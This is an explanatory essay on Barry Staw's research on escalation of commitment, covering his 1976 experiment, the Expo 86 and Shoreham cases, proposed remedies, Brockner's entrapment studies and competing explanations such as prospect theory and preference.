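# Barry Staw's research on escalation of commitment

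## What did Staw's 1976 experiment do, and what did it find?

Escalation of commitment, commonly called throwing good money after bad, is the tendency to continue or increase investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Examples include a company that keeps funding a product nobody buys and a government that sends more troops to a war it is losing. Researchers in psychology, management and economics have studied it, and much of their work builds on a single experiment by Barry Staw, an organizational psychologist then at the University of Illinois. Staw first circulated the study as a working paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1974), and published it in 1976.

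Staw predicted that, under certain conditions, bad results would lead people to invest more. One would normally expect them to invest less, or at most the same amount, because people generally repeat what has worked and drop what has not. Economic advice about sunk costs leads to the same expectation. A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover, so economists say it should not affect the next decision. An investor should consider only what the next dollar will earn.

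The Vietnam War was the standard example of escalation. The paper's title plays on "Waist Deep in the Big Muddy", a 1967 Pete Seeger song in which a captain orders his platoon ever further into a river, and most listeners understood the reference to the war. In 1965 George Ball, the under secretary of state, had warned President Johnson that once American troops began to take heavy casualties, the country would find it almost impossible to stop before achieving its full objectives. Staw quoted that memorandum in a 1981 review. But a war is poor evidence for a psychological claim, because a government that sends more troops may have strategic reasons, or at least reasons that nobody can rule out afterwards. A simulation would let Staw change one factor at a time.

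The prediction came from research on cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's name for the discomfort of holding two beliefs that clash. Festinger argued that people relieve the discomfort by changing one of the beliefs. In the best-known experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a tedious task had been enjoyable. The students who got $1 had little excuse for the lie, and they afterwards rated the task as more enjoyable than the others did.

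The beliefs "I am a competent manager" and "my decision is losing money" clash in the same way, but a manager with a budget has another option. Instead of forming a higher opinion of the decision, the manager can put more money into it and hope that it succeeds. Staw called the motive self-justification, the wish to make one's earlier decision look right to oneself or to others. It should be strongest in people who made the decision themselves and then saw it go badly, since people who inherited the decision have much less to defend and those whose decision worked out have no need to defend it.

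### The task

Staw recruited 240 business students, who took part for course credit. He presented the exercise as a study of how well people make decisions with varying amounts of information, and assured the students that they had enough information. Each student played a financial officer of the fictitious A & S Company, whose two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products, were both in decline.

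*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reprints the case figures from Staw's own materials, with the dates moved forward 14 years to make the case look current. Without that shift, the case opens in 1967, when the two divisions had very similar records over the previous ten years. Sales of Industrial Products had risen from $670 million to an estimated $791 million, while its earnings had fallen from $15.31 million to a loss of $0.80 million. Consumer Products had gone from earnings of $14.42 million to a loss of $0.63 million, on sales of $769 million.

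The directors had decided to give an extra $10 million for research and development to only one division. The student picked the division based on expected future earnings and wrote a short explanation of the choice.

The second part of the case jumped to 1972. The student now saw five more years of results, in which one division had recovered and the other had sunk further:

| Year | Improving division: sales ($m) | Improving division: earnings ($m) | Declining division: sales ($m) | Declining division: earnings ($m) |
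|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 818 | 0.02 | 771 | −1.12 |
| 1969 | 829 | −0.09 | 774 | −1.96 |
| 1970 | 827 | −0.23 | 762 | −3.87 |
| 1971 | 846 | 0.06 | 778 | −3.83 |
| 1972 | 910 | 1.28 | 783 | −4.16 |

This time the student had $20 million of research money to split between the divisions in any proportion. Staw measured commitment by the amount the student gave to the division that had received the first $10 million.

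One of the two things Staw varied was the result. For half the students, the division that had received the first $10 million was the one that improved, and for the other half it was the one that declined. Staw assigned the results at random, regardless of which division the student had picked, so students who got bad news had not chosen any worse than students who got good news.

The other factor was personal responsibility, which in these experiments means having made the initial decision rather than inheriting it. Half the students went through both parts as described. The other half read that an earlier officer of the company had made the first choice, saw how it had turned out, and made only the decision about the $20 million. Crossing the two factors gives a 2 × 2 design, with four groups of about 60 students (own choice or a predecessor's, good results or bad).

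### Where the money went

The students who had chosen a division and then seen it fail put the most money back into it. Armstrong and colleagues report that, among the 119 students who made the first choice, those who saw bad results put an average of 64.8 percent of the new money into their original division, while those who saw good results put in 46.0 percent. Out of $20 million, that is $12.96 million compared with $9.2 million, a difference of $3.76 million.

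Students whose first choice had prospered gave it 46 percent of the new $20 million. The other $10.8 million went to the division they had passed over, which was losing more almost every year. Students whose first choice had declined gave it $12.96 million. On average, then, students who made the first choice favored the declining division whether or not they had picked it. They gave about $2.2 million more to a declining division they had picked than to one with the same five years of figures that they had not picked. The larger gap of $3.76 million, between what students gave their first choice when it declined and when it prospered, is therefore not a clean measure of attachment to one's own decision, because an inclination to support the weaker division would produce such a gap without any self-justification.

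The students who inherited the first decision serve as a control. If people simply like to rescue weak divisions, these students should do so as readily as those who made the first decision.

Staw's analysis turned up three effects. Students put more money into the original division after bad results than after good ones, averaging over who had chosen it. They also put in more when they had chosen it themselves, averaging over the results. Statisticians call these main effects. The third was an interaction, a result in which the effect of one experimental factor depends on the level of another: bad news raised investment more among the students who had made the first choice than among the inheritors. (One later account has the first of these backwards. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found more money going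 to successful projects in their own data and describe this as consistent with Staw, whose percentages run the other way.)

Staw based the case for self-justification on the interaction between the two factors, because each main effect could be explained without it. Participants might have given more money after bad results because a struggling division seemed to need it, and more money to their own pick because people think well of what they choose, whatever the results. Neither explanation accounts for why the two factors would reinforce each other. Self-justification does, because it requires a person to be responsible for a bad outcome, and only one of the four groups was in that position.

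This is an inference from how participants allocated money. Staw did not measure their motives, and other researchers have since proposed different explanations for the responsibility effect, the finding that people invest more in a failing option when they chose it themselves. Escalation does not seem to require both responsibility and bad results. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates, found that each contributes to escalation but neither is necessary. Attempts to repeat the 1976 study have had mixed results, ranging from no effect of responsibility in Białek and colleagues' data to partial support in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025).

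### Two follow-ups

The 1976 task had only one round of bad news, so it left out most of what made Vietnam the example of escalation. A war escalates over years, with repeated setbacks and a new decision after each. Staw and Frederick Fox studied repeated setbacks in *Escalation*, a 1975 working paper published in 1977. Their subjects went through three rounds of bad news and made a new allocation in each.

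The students responsible for the first choice became less committed as the bad news continued. If losses increase the need for self-justification, their commitment should have risen each round, because every failed investment adds to what the investor has to defend. Later experiments by other researchers had similar results. Armstrong and colleagues, citing work by Bruce McCain (1986) and by Howard Garland and Stephanie Newport (1991), summarize the pattern as initial escalation that does not persist under repeated negative feedback.

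The word "escalation" overstates what these experiments found. In his 1981 review, Staw described a cycle in which people try to recoup a loss by committing more, suffer a further loss, and commit more again. In the experiments done by then, people committed heavily right after a failure but then retreated. That may be all there is to the individual psychology, and the long cycles seen in wars and large projects may owe more to the organizations around the decision maker. Or three rounds on paper, with only course credit at stake, may be too unlike real decisions to produce the cycle.

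Staw's next study, with Jerry Ross in 1978, varied the explanation subjects received for a setback. Some learned that the cause lay outside the project and was unlikely to recur, while others learned that it lay in the project itself and would probably persist. Subjects invested more when the cause was external and unlikely to recur.

This result is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of self-justification. An outside cause already clears the decision maker of blame, so if people reinvested only to justify themselves, a setback that was nobody's fault should have drawn less money. The subjects behaved more like ordinary investors, who hold on when the trouble looks temporary and pull back when it looks inherent. Self-justification may have played a part, but the subjects were also thinking about the future.

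### The objection that the task has no right answer

Subjects who were thinking about the future could not tell from the case which division was the better investment, a problem Gregory Northcraft and Gerrit Wolf raised in 1984. By the standard economic rule, an investor at any decision point should estimate the return on further investment in each option and choose the higher. Staw's students could not do this because they had sales and earnings for the two divisions, but no information about what a dollar of research had earned in either.

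The figures in the table can support different decisions. If a student had chosen the declining division, that division had received $10 million for research and then lost nearly $15 million over five years, while the other had returned to profit with no extra money. The student could conclude that the research had been a waste, or that the healthy division was managing well enough alone and research begun in 1967 might not show up in earnings by 1972. Northcraft and Wolf pointed out that it is reasonable to ignore early losses where revenue lags behind costs. The student could not tell from the case how either division would have done without the money.

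Michael Bowen made the broader version of the argument in 1987, asking whether escalation studies had shown people making errors or facing dilemmas. When feedback is ambiguous, staying with a project for another round can be a reasonable response to uncertainty. In *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988) built a system dynamics model, which simulates how quantities change through feedback over time. The model produced investment past the point where benefits equal costs, without any decision error. This doesn't show that real investors make no mistakes, but it does show that the pattern alone isn't proof of one.

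Armstrong and colleagues ran the case themselves, relabeling the research money as advertising and then as product design. In one run, 31 percent of the subjects wrote afterwards that they had not had enough information to decide, and in another, 61 percent said that more would have been desirable. Subjects typically wanted to spread the money because they were uncertain, and to avoid abrupt changes until they knew more, which seemed sensible to the experimenters. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a person could rationally justify investing in either division, and that studies of this type had shown only that people decide differently after bad results, not that they decide wrongly.

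This criticism of the comparison between good and bad results seems right. The two groups of students saw different results for the division they had backed, so there is no reason they should have split the money the same way.

This objection has much less force against the responsibility effect. The students being compared had the same figures, but some had made the first choice themselves and others had read that a predecessor made it. A division's prospects do not depend on who picked it five years earlier, so whatever the right split is, it should be the same for both groups. Białek and colleagues make this point using expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice.

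The reply is limited, partly because the two groups differed in more than who made the first choice. The students who made it had also studied the early figures in order to decide and had written out their reasons. Białek and colleagues, who left the written explanation out of their version, note that having to elaborate on a choice makes people remember the relevant information better. The students who made the first choice had also picked the division they thought more promising, unlike those who inherited the choice, and they might have kept believing in it despite some bad news without any wish to save face.

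We also can't tell from an inconsistency between the two groups which of them went wrong. The students who made the first choice may have given a failing division too much, or those who inherited that choice may have given it too little. If Armstrong and colleagues are right that either investment was defensible, the difference may have cost the imaginary company nothing. The 1976 experiment can show that something that should be irrelevant systematically biased the students' decisions, without showing that anyone lost money as a result.

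An experiment would need a different case to show a loss. Armstrong and colleagues suggest giving subjects enough information to work out the correct decision, such as the net present value of each option (its expected future returns, discounted to today's money, minus its cost). They suspect the bias might then disappear. If students who had chosen the worse division still put more money into it, even though the case stated that the other division offered a better return, it would be fair to say they had made an error.

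## How did Staw and Ross explain escalation in organizations, and how did they propose to stop it?

The students in the 1976 experiment had no boss and no job to lose, so if they were defending their choice of division, they were doing so mostly to themselves. A manager or politician also has to defend decisions to other people. Over the following decade, Staw and his co-authors studied that pressure and then the decision maker's organization, and they came to treat self-justification as one of several causes of escalation.

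In *The Trapped Administrator* (1979), Frederick Fox and Staw put business students in the role of administrators whose policy was doing badly. They varied how secure the administrator's job was and how much resistance the policy had met. Students escalated most when their job was insecure and the policy had met resistance. An administrator who could be fired, and who has pushed a policy through against opposition, has a lot to lose by admitting that the opponents were right, even though neither job insecurity nor resistance makes a failing policy more likely to recover.

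Persistence can also earn a leader admiration. Staw and Ross (1980) gave people written accounts of an administrator who either stuck to one policy through repeated bad results or tried a new one after each failure. The administrator eventually succeeded in some accounts and failed in others. Readers gave the highest ratings to the administrator who stuck to the policy and finally succeeded, and these ratings were higher than the separate effects of consistency and success would predict. Practicing managers valued consistency most and psychology students least. A manager who quits a failing project gives up any chance of this admiration, so persisting can be a good bet for the manager's career even when it is bad for the organization.

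In his 1981 review, Staw built these results into a model of what commits a person to a course of action. People weigh how likely future outcomes are and how much they would be worth, as in ordinary economics. They are also influenced by norms of consistency, the shared expectation that good leaders stick to their plans, and by the motive to justify earlier decisions, which grows when they are responsible for losses and under pressure to look competent. This motive can distort their estimates of future outcomes, because people who want a decision to look right may search for good news and so overrate its chance of success.

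### Four classes of determinants

The 1981 model describes one person deciding. In a 1987 chapter, *Behavior in Escalation Situations*, Staw and Ross proposed a separate model for organizations, with four classes of determinants. (The 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues later sorted its evidence by the same classes.)

Project determinants are the objective features of a project, such as the size of its payoff, the resale value of its assets, and the cost of closing it down. A half-built bridge earns nothing and has little resale value, which is a real reason to finish it. Psychological determinants include self-justification and errors in handling information, such as reading ambiguous figures as good news. Social determinants come from other people's opinions and include the wish to save face and the admiration for leaders who persist.

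Organizational determinants, which Staw and Ross also called structural, tie the institution itself to a project. Political allies may demand that the project continue. The organization may have made what Staw and Ross called side-bets, by hiring staff or buying equipment on the assumption that the project will continue. A project can also become so central to the organization's identity that nobody seriously considers ending it.

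Staw and Ross claimed that these forces tend to arrive in order. A project begins because its economics look good. When results worsen, psychological and social forces keep the decision maker committed, and organizational forces build up until they can sustain the project by themselves. The order is plausible because people have no losses to justify until results worsen, and side-bets take time to accumulate. It implies that replacing the person in charge should help early on but much less later.

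Laboratory experiments could not easily test any of this. *Full-Cycle Micro-Organizational Behavior Research* (Chatman and Flynn, 2005), which draws on an interview with Staw, reports that some of the determinants were hard to reproduce in an experiment and that the stakes there were too low. Staw had seen higher stakes in his own family, when his father put nearly all his life savings into a failing chain of discount stores. So Staw and Ross turned to two large public projects.

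### Expo 86

Expo 86 was a world's fair that British Columbia held in Vancouver from May to October 1986. In *Expo 86*, Ross and Staw (1986) presented the fair as a prototype of escalation. Its projected loss rose from $6 million in 1978 to over $300 million in 1985, but the provincial government stood by its plans throughout.

In their account, the fair began as an attractive proposal by the premier, William Bennett, for a province in recession. As the estimates worsened, Bennett argued harder for it and staked so much of his career on it that he might have lost office by withdrawing. Later, interest groups came to depend on the fair, and stopping it became expensive in itself. By the summer of 1985, the Toronto *Globe and Mail* had run a headline describing Expo "as Costly to Kill as to Save".

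Ross and Staw also described a $78 million project that had become a $1.5 billion one. That comparison exaggerates the growth. Bowen and Radzicki (1991) report in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* that the fair's own budget was $802 million and that participants were to invest the other $698 million. The fair had also changed by then, from a modest exhibition about transportation to one with a second theme, communications, and a former theme park manager running it.

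The organizers expected $491 million in revenue against the $802 million in costs, which left the projected deficit of $311 million. Some of that deficit was deliberate, because the planners kept admission cheap and discounted the season passes to attract repeat visits. They started a lottery to cover the shortfall. In a December 1983 report, a consultant forecast $172 million in extra provincial taxes and $400 million in extra federal taxes. The provincial taxes would have covered only about 55 percent of the deficit, so the case for the fair also depended on benefits such as new infrastructure, federal spending in the province and public morale.

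Bennett could have stopped fairly cheaply in April 1984. That month Jim Pattison, who chaired the corporation running the fair, advised him to cancel it unless the construction unions quickly accepted a settlement guaranteeing labor peace. Pattison put the write-off at about $80 million plus some lawsuits, compared with about $950 million if they struggled on to the end of 1985. He admitted that canceling would embarrass the province and hurt its investment prospects for years.

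The province went ahead with the fair. At those prices, it is hard to argue that it already had to continue because of the cost of stopping, although Bennett later said that starting construction had been the point of no return. Either the psychological and social forces were already strong, or Bennett thought the fair was worth the money.

### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company announced its Shoreham nuclear plant in 1966, at an estimated cost of $75 million. In *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, Ross and Staw (1993) traced the project over the next 23 years, as its cost rose to more than $5 billion.

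Construction began in 1973. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to stricter safety rules and stronger local opposition. The decisive setback came in 1983, when Suffolk County declared that it could not safely evacuate residents in an emergency, and Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county. The company could not get a full operating license without a workable evacuation plan, but it still finished the plant and ran low-power tests.

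In 1989, the company agreed to give up the plant in a deal with New York State. In return, the state supported rate increases that passed most of the cost on to customers. Shoreham never went into commercial operation.

The deal fits the idea that organizational forces dominate late in a project. A company that had sunk $5 billion into one plant could not write it off alone without risking its survival, whatever its managers privately thought of the plant. The state made stopping affordable. Chatman and Flynn count both cases as support for the claimed order of determinants, but Ross and Staw had proposed that order in the Expo article, so only Shoreham could test it independently.

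### Escalation without error

Both accounts rest on the assumption that someone should have stopped sooner. Radzicki and colleagues derived a simulation from a larger model of Expo 86. It shows how a manager could follow a sensible rule and still produce the same budget history.

The simulated manager starts a four-year project expecting $500,000 in costs and $750,000 in benefits. From then on, each additional dollar spent brings in less than a dollar. The manager updates the forecasts as results arrive, and in month 17 the expected total cost rises above the expected total benefit. The manager finishes the project anyway, because the manager's rule is to stop only when finishing would lose more than stopping.

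In the model's equations, the two losses are:

- Loss from stopping = past costs − past benefits + penalty for stopping
- Loss from finishing = total costs − total benefits

Past costs and past benefits are in both lines, so they cancel. The manager should therefore continue whenever

remaining benefits + penalty for stopping > remaining costs.

This is the textbook rule, which ignores sunk costs. A project whose total costs clearly exceed its total benefits can still pass the test if most of the money has been spent and most of the benefits are yet to come. The main evidence for calling Expo an escalation is its rising deficit, which doesn't show whether the fair passed the test.

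I'd be wrong to call the simulated manager blameless, though.

The penalty for stopping never exceeds $25,000, so the project continues mostly because of the forecasts. Halfway through, after two years of bad news, the original estimates still carry about a third of the weight in those forecasts. The two sides disagree about whether this is reasonable patience or a refusal to face facts.

Bowen and Radzicki accept that self-justification could inflate what a person expects from a project, especially benefits that nobody can measure. When they interviewed Bennett in May 1988, he said he had never tried to put a figure on the fair's long-term benefits. He said of the boost to public confidence, "You can't put a price on that." He may have been right about the benefits, but without a figure, anyone can claim that they outweigh a deficit of any size. Bennett was also speaking after the fair,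 and he had more reason than anyone to defend it.

Cases like these can show that governments and companies persist through enormous losses and suggest why, but they can't show what an uncommitted premier would have done with the same figures in April 1984. Ross and Staw also chose projects that had gone badly, which leaves out projects that faced similar pressures but were stopped, or that continued and paid off. Larger samples help with this. Chatman and Flynn describe a 1995 study by Staw and Ha Hoang, which found that professional basketball teams gave more playing time to players who had cost them more, and kept them longer, even after the researchers controlled for performance on the court.

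### The remedies, and a gamble with a right answer

Staw and Ross turned their account into advice for managers in a 1987 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Knowing When to Pull the Plug*. They recommended having different people make the initial and later decisions, or replacing the manager partway through. They also wanted companies to punish competent managers less for failure, for instance by telling them that a decision was good when they made it, even though it turned out badly. Because people dislike delivering bad news, Staw and Ross advised companies to reward honest reporting as much as success.

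In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions* (1989), Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested the first two ideas on 123 employees of an international engineering firm, all with managerial experience. In their scenario, the firm had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale. It had spent $60,000, and the customer now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. The employee could stop or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20 percent chance of recovering the full $100,000.

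Unlike Staw's 1976 task, this one has a right answer. Stopping loses $60,000 for certain. Continuing has an expected value of 0.2 × $0 + 0.8 × (−$100,000) = −$80,000, so it costs $20,000 more on average. The gamble breaks even only when the chance of success is 40 percent, since a 60 percent chance of losing $100,000 also comes to $60,000. (This takes the stated payoffs at face value. An employee who thought the sale was worth $200,000 to the firm could justify the gamble at 20 percent.)

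Half the employees read that they had approved the spending themselves, and half read that a predecessor had. They also received feedback that whoever had approved it had shown good judgment, or that the judgment had been poor and the result could be viewed as a disaster. The employees chose whether to continue, then gave the lowest chance of success at which they would spend the money.

| Who approved the spending | Feedback | Chose to continue | Lowest acceptable chance (average) |
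|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Good judgment | 21 of 31 (68%) | 29.1% |
| Employee | Poor judgment | 9 of 29 (31%) | 48.6% |
| Predecessor | Good judgment | 11 of 28 (39%) | 40.9% |
| Predecessor | Poor judgment | 15 of 30 (50%) | 39.6% |

The reassurance that Staw and Ross recommended backfired. Among employees responsible for the first decision, those told that their judgment had been good were more than twice as likely to continue.

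In the last column, the employees who inherited the decision set their threshold, on average, almost exactly at the correct 40 percent, whatever the feedback. Those who had made the decision themselves set theirs too low after praise and too high after blame. Responsibility made people sensitive to feedback in both directions, which supports handing decisions over, though for a different reason from the one Staw and Ross gave. The inheritors' individual answers varied widely, however, so the averages make them look more accurate than they were. Of the 58 in the table, 26 took the losing gamble.

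Barton and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that firms might do better to keep the original managers and frame disappointing results negatively. Praise for the original decision may have suggested that the project was sound, and the responsible employees who received it rated further spending as less risky. Staw and Ross wanted to reduce the personal consequences of failure for the manager, which is different from praising the original decision. The wording of the options also changed with the feedback, from saving $40,000 to accepting a loss of $60,000, so the effect of praise is hard to isolate. A firm that regularly blames its managers may also make them insecure, and insecure administrators escalated most in Fox and Staw's simulation.

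In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Simonson and Staw compared several techniques in an experiment modeled on the 1976 one. The three that worked best were making bad outcomes less threatening, setting minimum targets that would trigger a change of policy if the project missed them, and judging people on how they decided instead of on the result. The success of the first need not contradict Barton and colleagues, because a person can believe that failure will do them little harm without believing that they chose well.

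Judging people on their decision process has since lost much of its support. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect. They again found none in a second experiment with a stronger manipulation and more participants. They did not test minimum targets, which also answer Bowen's objection that bad news cannot show that a project has failed unless someone has said beforehand what would count as failure.

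### Handing the decision to someone else

Replacing the decision maker follows most directly from the responsibility effect, and there is some evidence that it improves decisions. In *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023), participants were more likely to keep investing when they had made the first decision themselves than when a computer had made it, even if they knew the computer had chosen optimally. Their reinvestment decisions also had a lower expected value when they had made the first decision themselves.

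It is less clear that the benefit lasts. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) tested the remedy in two experiments in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* and reported no evidence in the first that the benefit was stable over time. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of repeated studies, lists their paper as a replication of Staw's 1976 experiment and its outcome as mixed. One reason the benefit may fade is that a successor who approves another round of money is then responsible for that round.

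Replacing a project's manager may help very little if the new manager is a known supporter of the project. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that people who had not made the first choice but preferred the chosen option reinvested about as much as those who had made it.

Sympathy with the predecessor can have a similar effect. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, gave 55 students a version of Staw's case in which someone else had backed the failing division. Students who had imagined that person's thoughts and feelings put more money into the division than students who had tried to stay objective. Two further experiments, with 54 and 33 students, found effects in the same direction. The samples are small and two of the three results only just reached statistical significance, so the size of the effect is uncertain.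 Gunia and colleagues recommend bringing in true outsiders, whom they contrast with Lyndon Johnson, who inherited the Vietnam War from a president of his own party.

Even a new leader from outside the company may arrive too late to stop escalation. Long Island Lighting brought in William Catacosinos as chief executive in 1984 but kept seeking a license for its Shoreham nuclear plant for another five years.

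## What did Brockner's entrapment studies add, and is self-justification the cause?

The students in Staw's experiments made one or a few large decisions with a fictional company's money, but many real losses build up in smaller steps. Someone may spend forty minutes at a bus stop by repeatedly giving the bus another five, and the longer they wait, the harder it becomes to give up and walk. From the mid-1970s, the social psychologists Joel Brockner and Jeffrey Rubin studied this kind of escalation, in which small, repeated losses add up while a person pursues a goal. They called it entrapment.

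In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik had described a pure case, the dollar auction. The highest bidder gets a dollar bill, but the runner-up also has to pay. Someone who has bid 90 cents and then hears a bid of $1 will lose 90 cents by stopping. Bidding $1.10 would cut the loss to 10 cents, provided the rival gives up. The rival can reason the same way, so the bill may sell for well over a dollar.

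Entrapment experiments resemble this auction more than they resemble Staw's case. Participants spend their own time, or money they could otherwise take home, and one more step might always win the prize. In many versions, they also keep spending until they act to stop. Staw's students had to decide how to divide the $20 million, so they could not spend it by doing nothing. Entrapment researchers also use a different measure, recording how long people persist or how much they have spent when they quit.

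### Waiting for the dictionary

Rubin and Brockner (1975), in *Factors affecting entrapment in waiting situations*, offered 72 undergraduates a cash jackpot for solving a set of crossword clues. Some of the words were so difficult that the students needed a crossword dictionary. They had to wait in line for it, and it never came. Each minute they waited seemed to bring them closer to the jackpot but also shrank it.

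Rubin and Brockner varied how fast the jackpot shrank, whether the student had a chart showing its current value, and whether the student was supposedly first or third in line. They found a high level of entrapment overall, and even more when the jackpot shrank slowly, when there was no chart, and when the student was supposedly first in line.

Two of these results can be explained without any special psychology. Waiting costs less when the jackpot shrinks slowly, and a person at the front of the line can expect the dictionary sooner, so a rational student would also have waited longer in both cases. The chart, however, changed none of the payoffs. Its effect suggests that people stay partly because they lose track of what waiting costs them, which has little to do with defending an earlier decision.

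Brockner, Rubin and several co-authors came back to the chart in 1982 and found that timing mattered. A payoff chart reduced entrapment if people saw it early, but not if they saw it after they had already invested. This fits self-justification better, since people have nothing to defend at the start and more to defend later. (Anyone who quit early would never have seen the late chart, which would also weaken its average effect.)

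### Paying by the tick

In *Factors Affecting Entry into Psychological Traps*, Rubin, Brockner and colleagues (1980) replaced the line with a counter. Participants paid for every tick, hoping to win cash when the counter reached a computer-generated number or when a supposed rival quit. They could stop at any time. At each decision point, some had to signal the experimenter to continue, while others continued by doing nothing. A second experiment used a crossword puzzle and told participants that another person was working either independently or in competition with them.

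People persisted longer when they thought they had a rival. They also persisted longer when continuing was the default than when they had to choose it, but only in one of the two experiments. That result is hard to explain by self-justification. Someone who has chosen to continue five times is more responsible for the losses than someone who has merely failed to stop, so self-justification should make the person who chose persist longer. Inertia should make the person who continues by default persist longer.

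In a 1979 experiment, Brockner, Myril Shaw and Rubin compared active and passive investing and had some participants set a spending limit beforehand, either publicly or privately. *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) lists both factors among those that change how much people escalate. People who had announced a limit spent less. The wish to look consistent can keep a manager in a failing project, but here it helped people get out, because exceeding the limit would have meant publicly breaking their word.

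An audience can also either increase or reduce investment. In *Face-saving and entrapment*, Brockner, Rubin and Lang (1981) told half the participants about the advantages of investing cautiously and the other half about the advantages of investing a lot. The second group invested more than twice as much as the first. The advice had more influence on socially anxious people in front of a large audience than on people with little social anxiety in front of a small one. Participants seem to have done whatever they thought would look good, which meant stopping early for those who had heard the case for caution.

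The entrapment study closest to Staw's theory came in 1986. Brockner and his co-authors gave people discouraging feedback on a task, and led some to believe that their results reflected abilities they valued and others to believe that the results were a matter of luck. People persisted longer when they thought the failure reflected on their abilities. This fits self-justification, because bad luck doesn't threaten people's self-image. But people who think a task depends on skill may also expect to improve with practice, which gives them more reason to continue than people who think it depends on luck, apart from any need to justify themselves.

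### Replacing self-justification or adding to it

By the early 1990s, several other theories of escalation were competing with Staw's. In a 1992 review, Brockner sorted them into replacement theories, which attribute the results to something other than self-justification, and supplementary theories, which add a further cause alongside it. He found little evidence that any replacement theory explained escalation better than self-justification did, and he expected progress to come from supplementary theories.

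The distinction between supplementing and replacing self-justification is useful because experiments often show that some other factor matters, and authors then write as if self-justification did not. A supplementary theory only has to show an additional effect, while a replacement must also explain the responsibility effect. Still, if two theories explain that effect equally well, Brockner's standard favors self-justification mainly because it came first.

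### Prospect theory

According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people take more risk when they see their options as losses. A loss of $100,000 feels worse than a loss of $60,000, but not two-thirds worse, so people will gamble to escape a certain loss.

Barton and colleagues' choice between a certain loss of $60,000 and a gamble on losing $100,000 or nothing shows how far this could go. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that the pain of a loss grows with its size raised to the power 0.88. In thousands of dollars, that gives 36.7 for the smaller loss and 57.5 for the larger one. Continuing therefore feels better whenever

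chance of failure × 57.5 < 36.7.

The chance of failure has to be below 64 percent, so the theory predicts that people will accept a 36 percent chance of success, compared with 40 percent under a neutral calculation. The theory also holds that people give likely outcomes too little weight, and also including the 1992 estimates of this effect lowers the threshold to about 24 percent. Employees who had approved the spending and heard it praised set an average threshold of 29.1 percent, which the theory could explain without any self-justification.

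However, the employees who inherited the decision faced the same losses and set their threshold at about 40 percent. The prospect theory explanation, which Glen Whyte proposed in 1986, has to account for this difference. According to the summary of the theory in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012), people who made the first decision experience the bad news as a loss, while those who inherited it do not. That sounds plausible, but it still relies on responsibility to explain why people experience a loss.

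Unlike self-justification, prospect theory predicts that loss framing should increase investment even among people with nothing to justify. Whyte's 1993 experiments support this prediction, since people escalated even when they had not been responsible for the money already spent. The evidence that wording alone has this effect is more mixed. Robert Rutledge (1995) found that responsibility mattered more for groups of three when the case described outcomes as losses instead of savings, while David Schoorman and colleagues (1994) found a framing effect only when participants had little information about the context.

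*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* tested framing with real money in a simplified poker game. In its third experiment, 80 people played 90 rounds. Half started with nothing and could gain up to 300 points a round, and the other half started with 27,000 points and could lose up to 300 a round. The payoffs were identical, but players in the loss version were more likely to keep betting.

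Loss framing mainly affected rounds in which a computer had placed the first bet. When players had placed it themselves, the wording made no difference to how often they bet again. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that responsibility had already pushed people close to their limit. Whyte's version of prospect theory predicts this pattern. If people already see their own failed bets as losses, loss framing should affect only how they see bets they inherited. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), so it supports Whyte only weakly.

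### Neglected opportunity costs

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1986) proposed that people continue with failing projects because they forget what else they could do with the money. An opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of a resource, and most project reports leave it out. When Northcraft and Neale pointed out the alternatives, people became less willing to continue. Self-justification gives no reason to expect this, because a reminder of other investments does not repair a person's self-image.

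Neglect of opportunity costs cannot replace self-justification, though, because it does not explain Staw's own experiment. The alternative use of the money was the other division, and every student was shown its sales and earnings, yet the responsibility effect still appeared. The theory seems to explain the waiting and counter tasks better, because people in them look at the prize and nothing draws their attention to what they are giving up.

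### Do people just prefer what they chose?

In 2009, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues made the most serious challenge to self-justification. They argued that preference could explain the whole responsibility effect, because people who choose an option usually prefer it, while only some of those who inherit it do.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that after bad news students put $13 million into a division they prefer and $9 million into one they don't, regardless of who made the first decision. Those who chose the division themselves will average $13 million. If half of those who inherited the choice would have made it too, they will average $11 million. The experiment would then show a $2 million responsibility effect without any self-justification.

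On this account, the effect should disappear when researchers compare people with the same preference, whereas some of it should remain if self-justification is a cause. The effect disappeared in both of Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiments, one on investing more money and one on sticking with a failing strategy for a task.

The poker experiments came out differently. In the second, 49 players first looked at each of 150 opening hands and said whether they would bet on it. Later they played the hands. In some rounds they placed the first bet themselves, and in others a computer placed it, either at random or by following the odds. The player then decided whether to pay 100 points for a second bet that returned 300 points for a win. This bet is worth placing when

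300 × (1 − chance of losing) > 100,

so whenever the chance of losing is below two-thirds. Players were more likely to place it if they had liked the opening hand. The responsibility effect remained even after the analysis controlled for that preference.

I doubt that this settles the matter.

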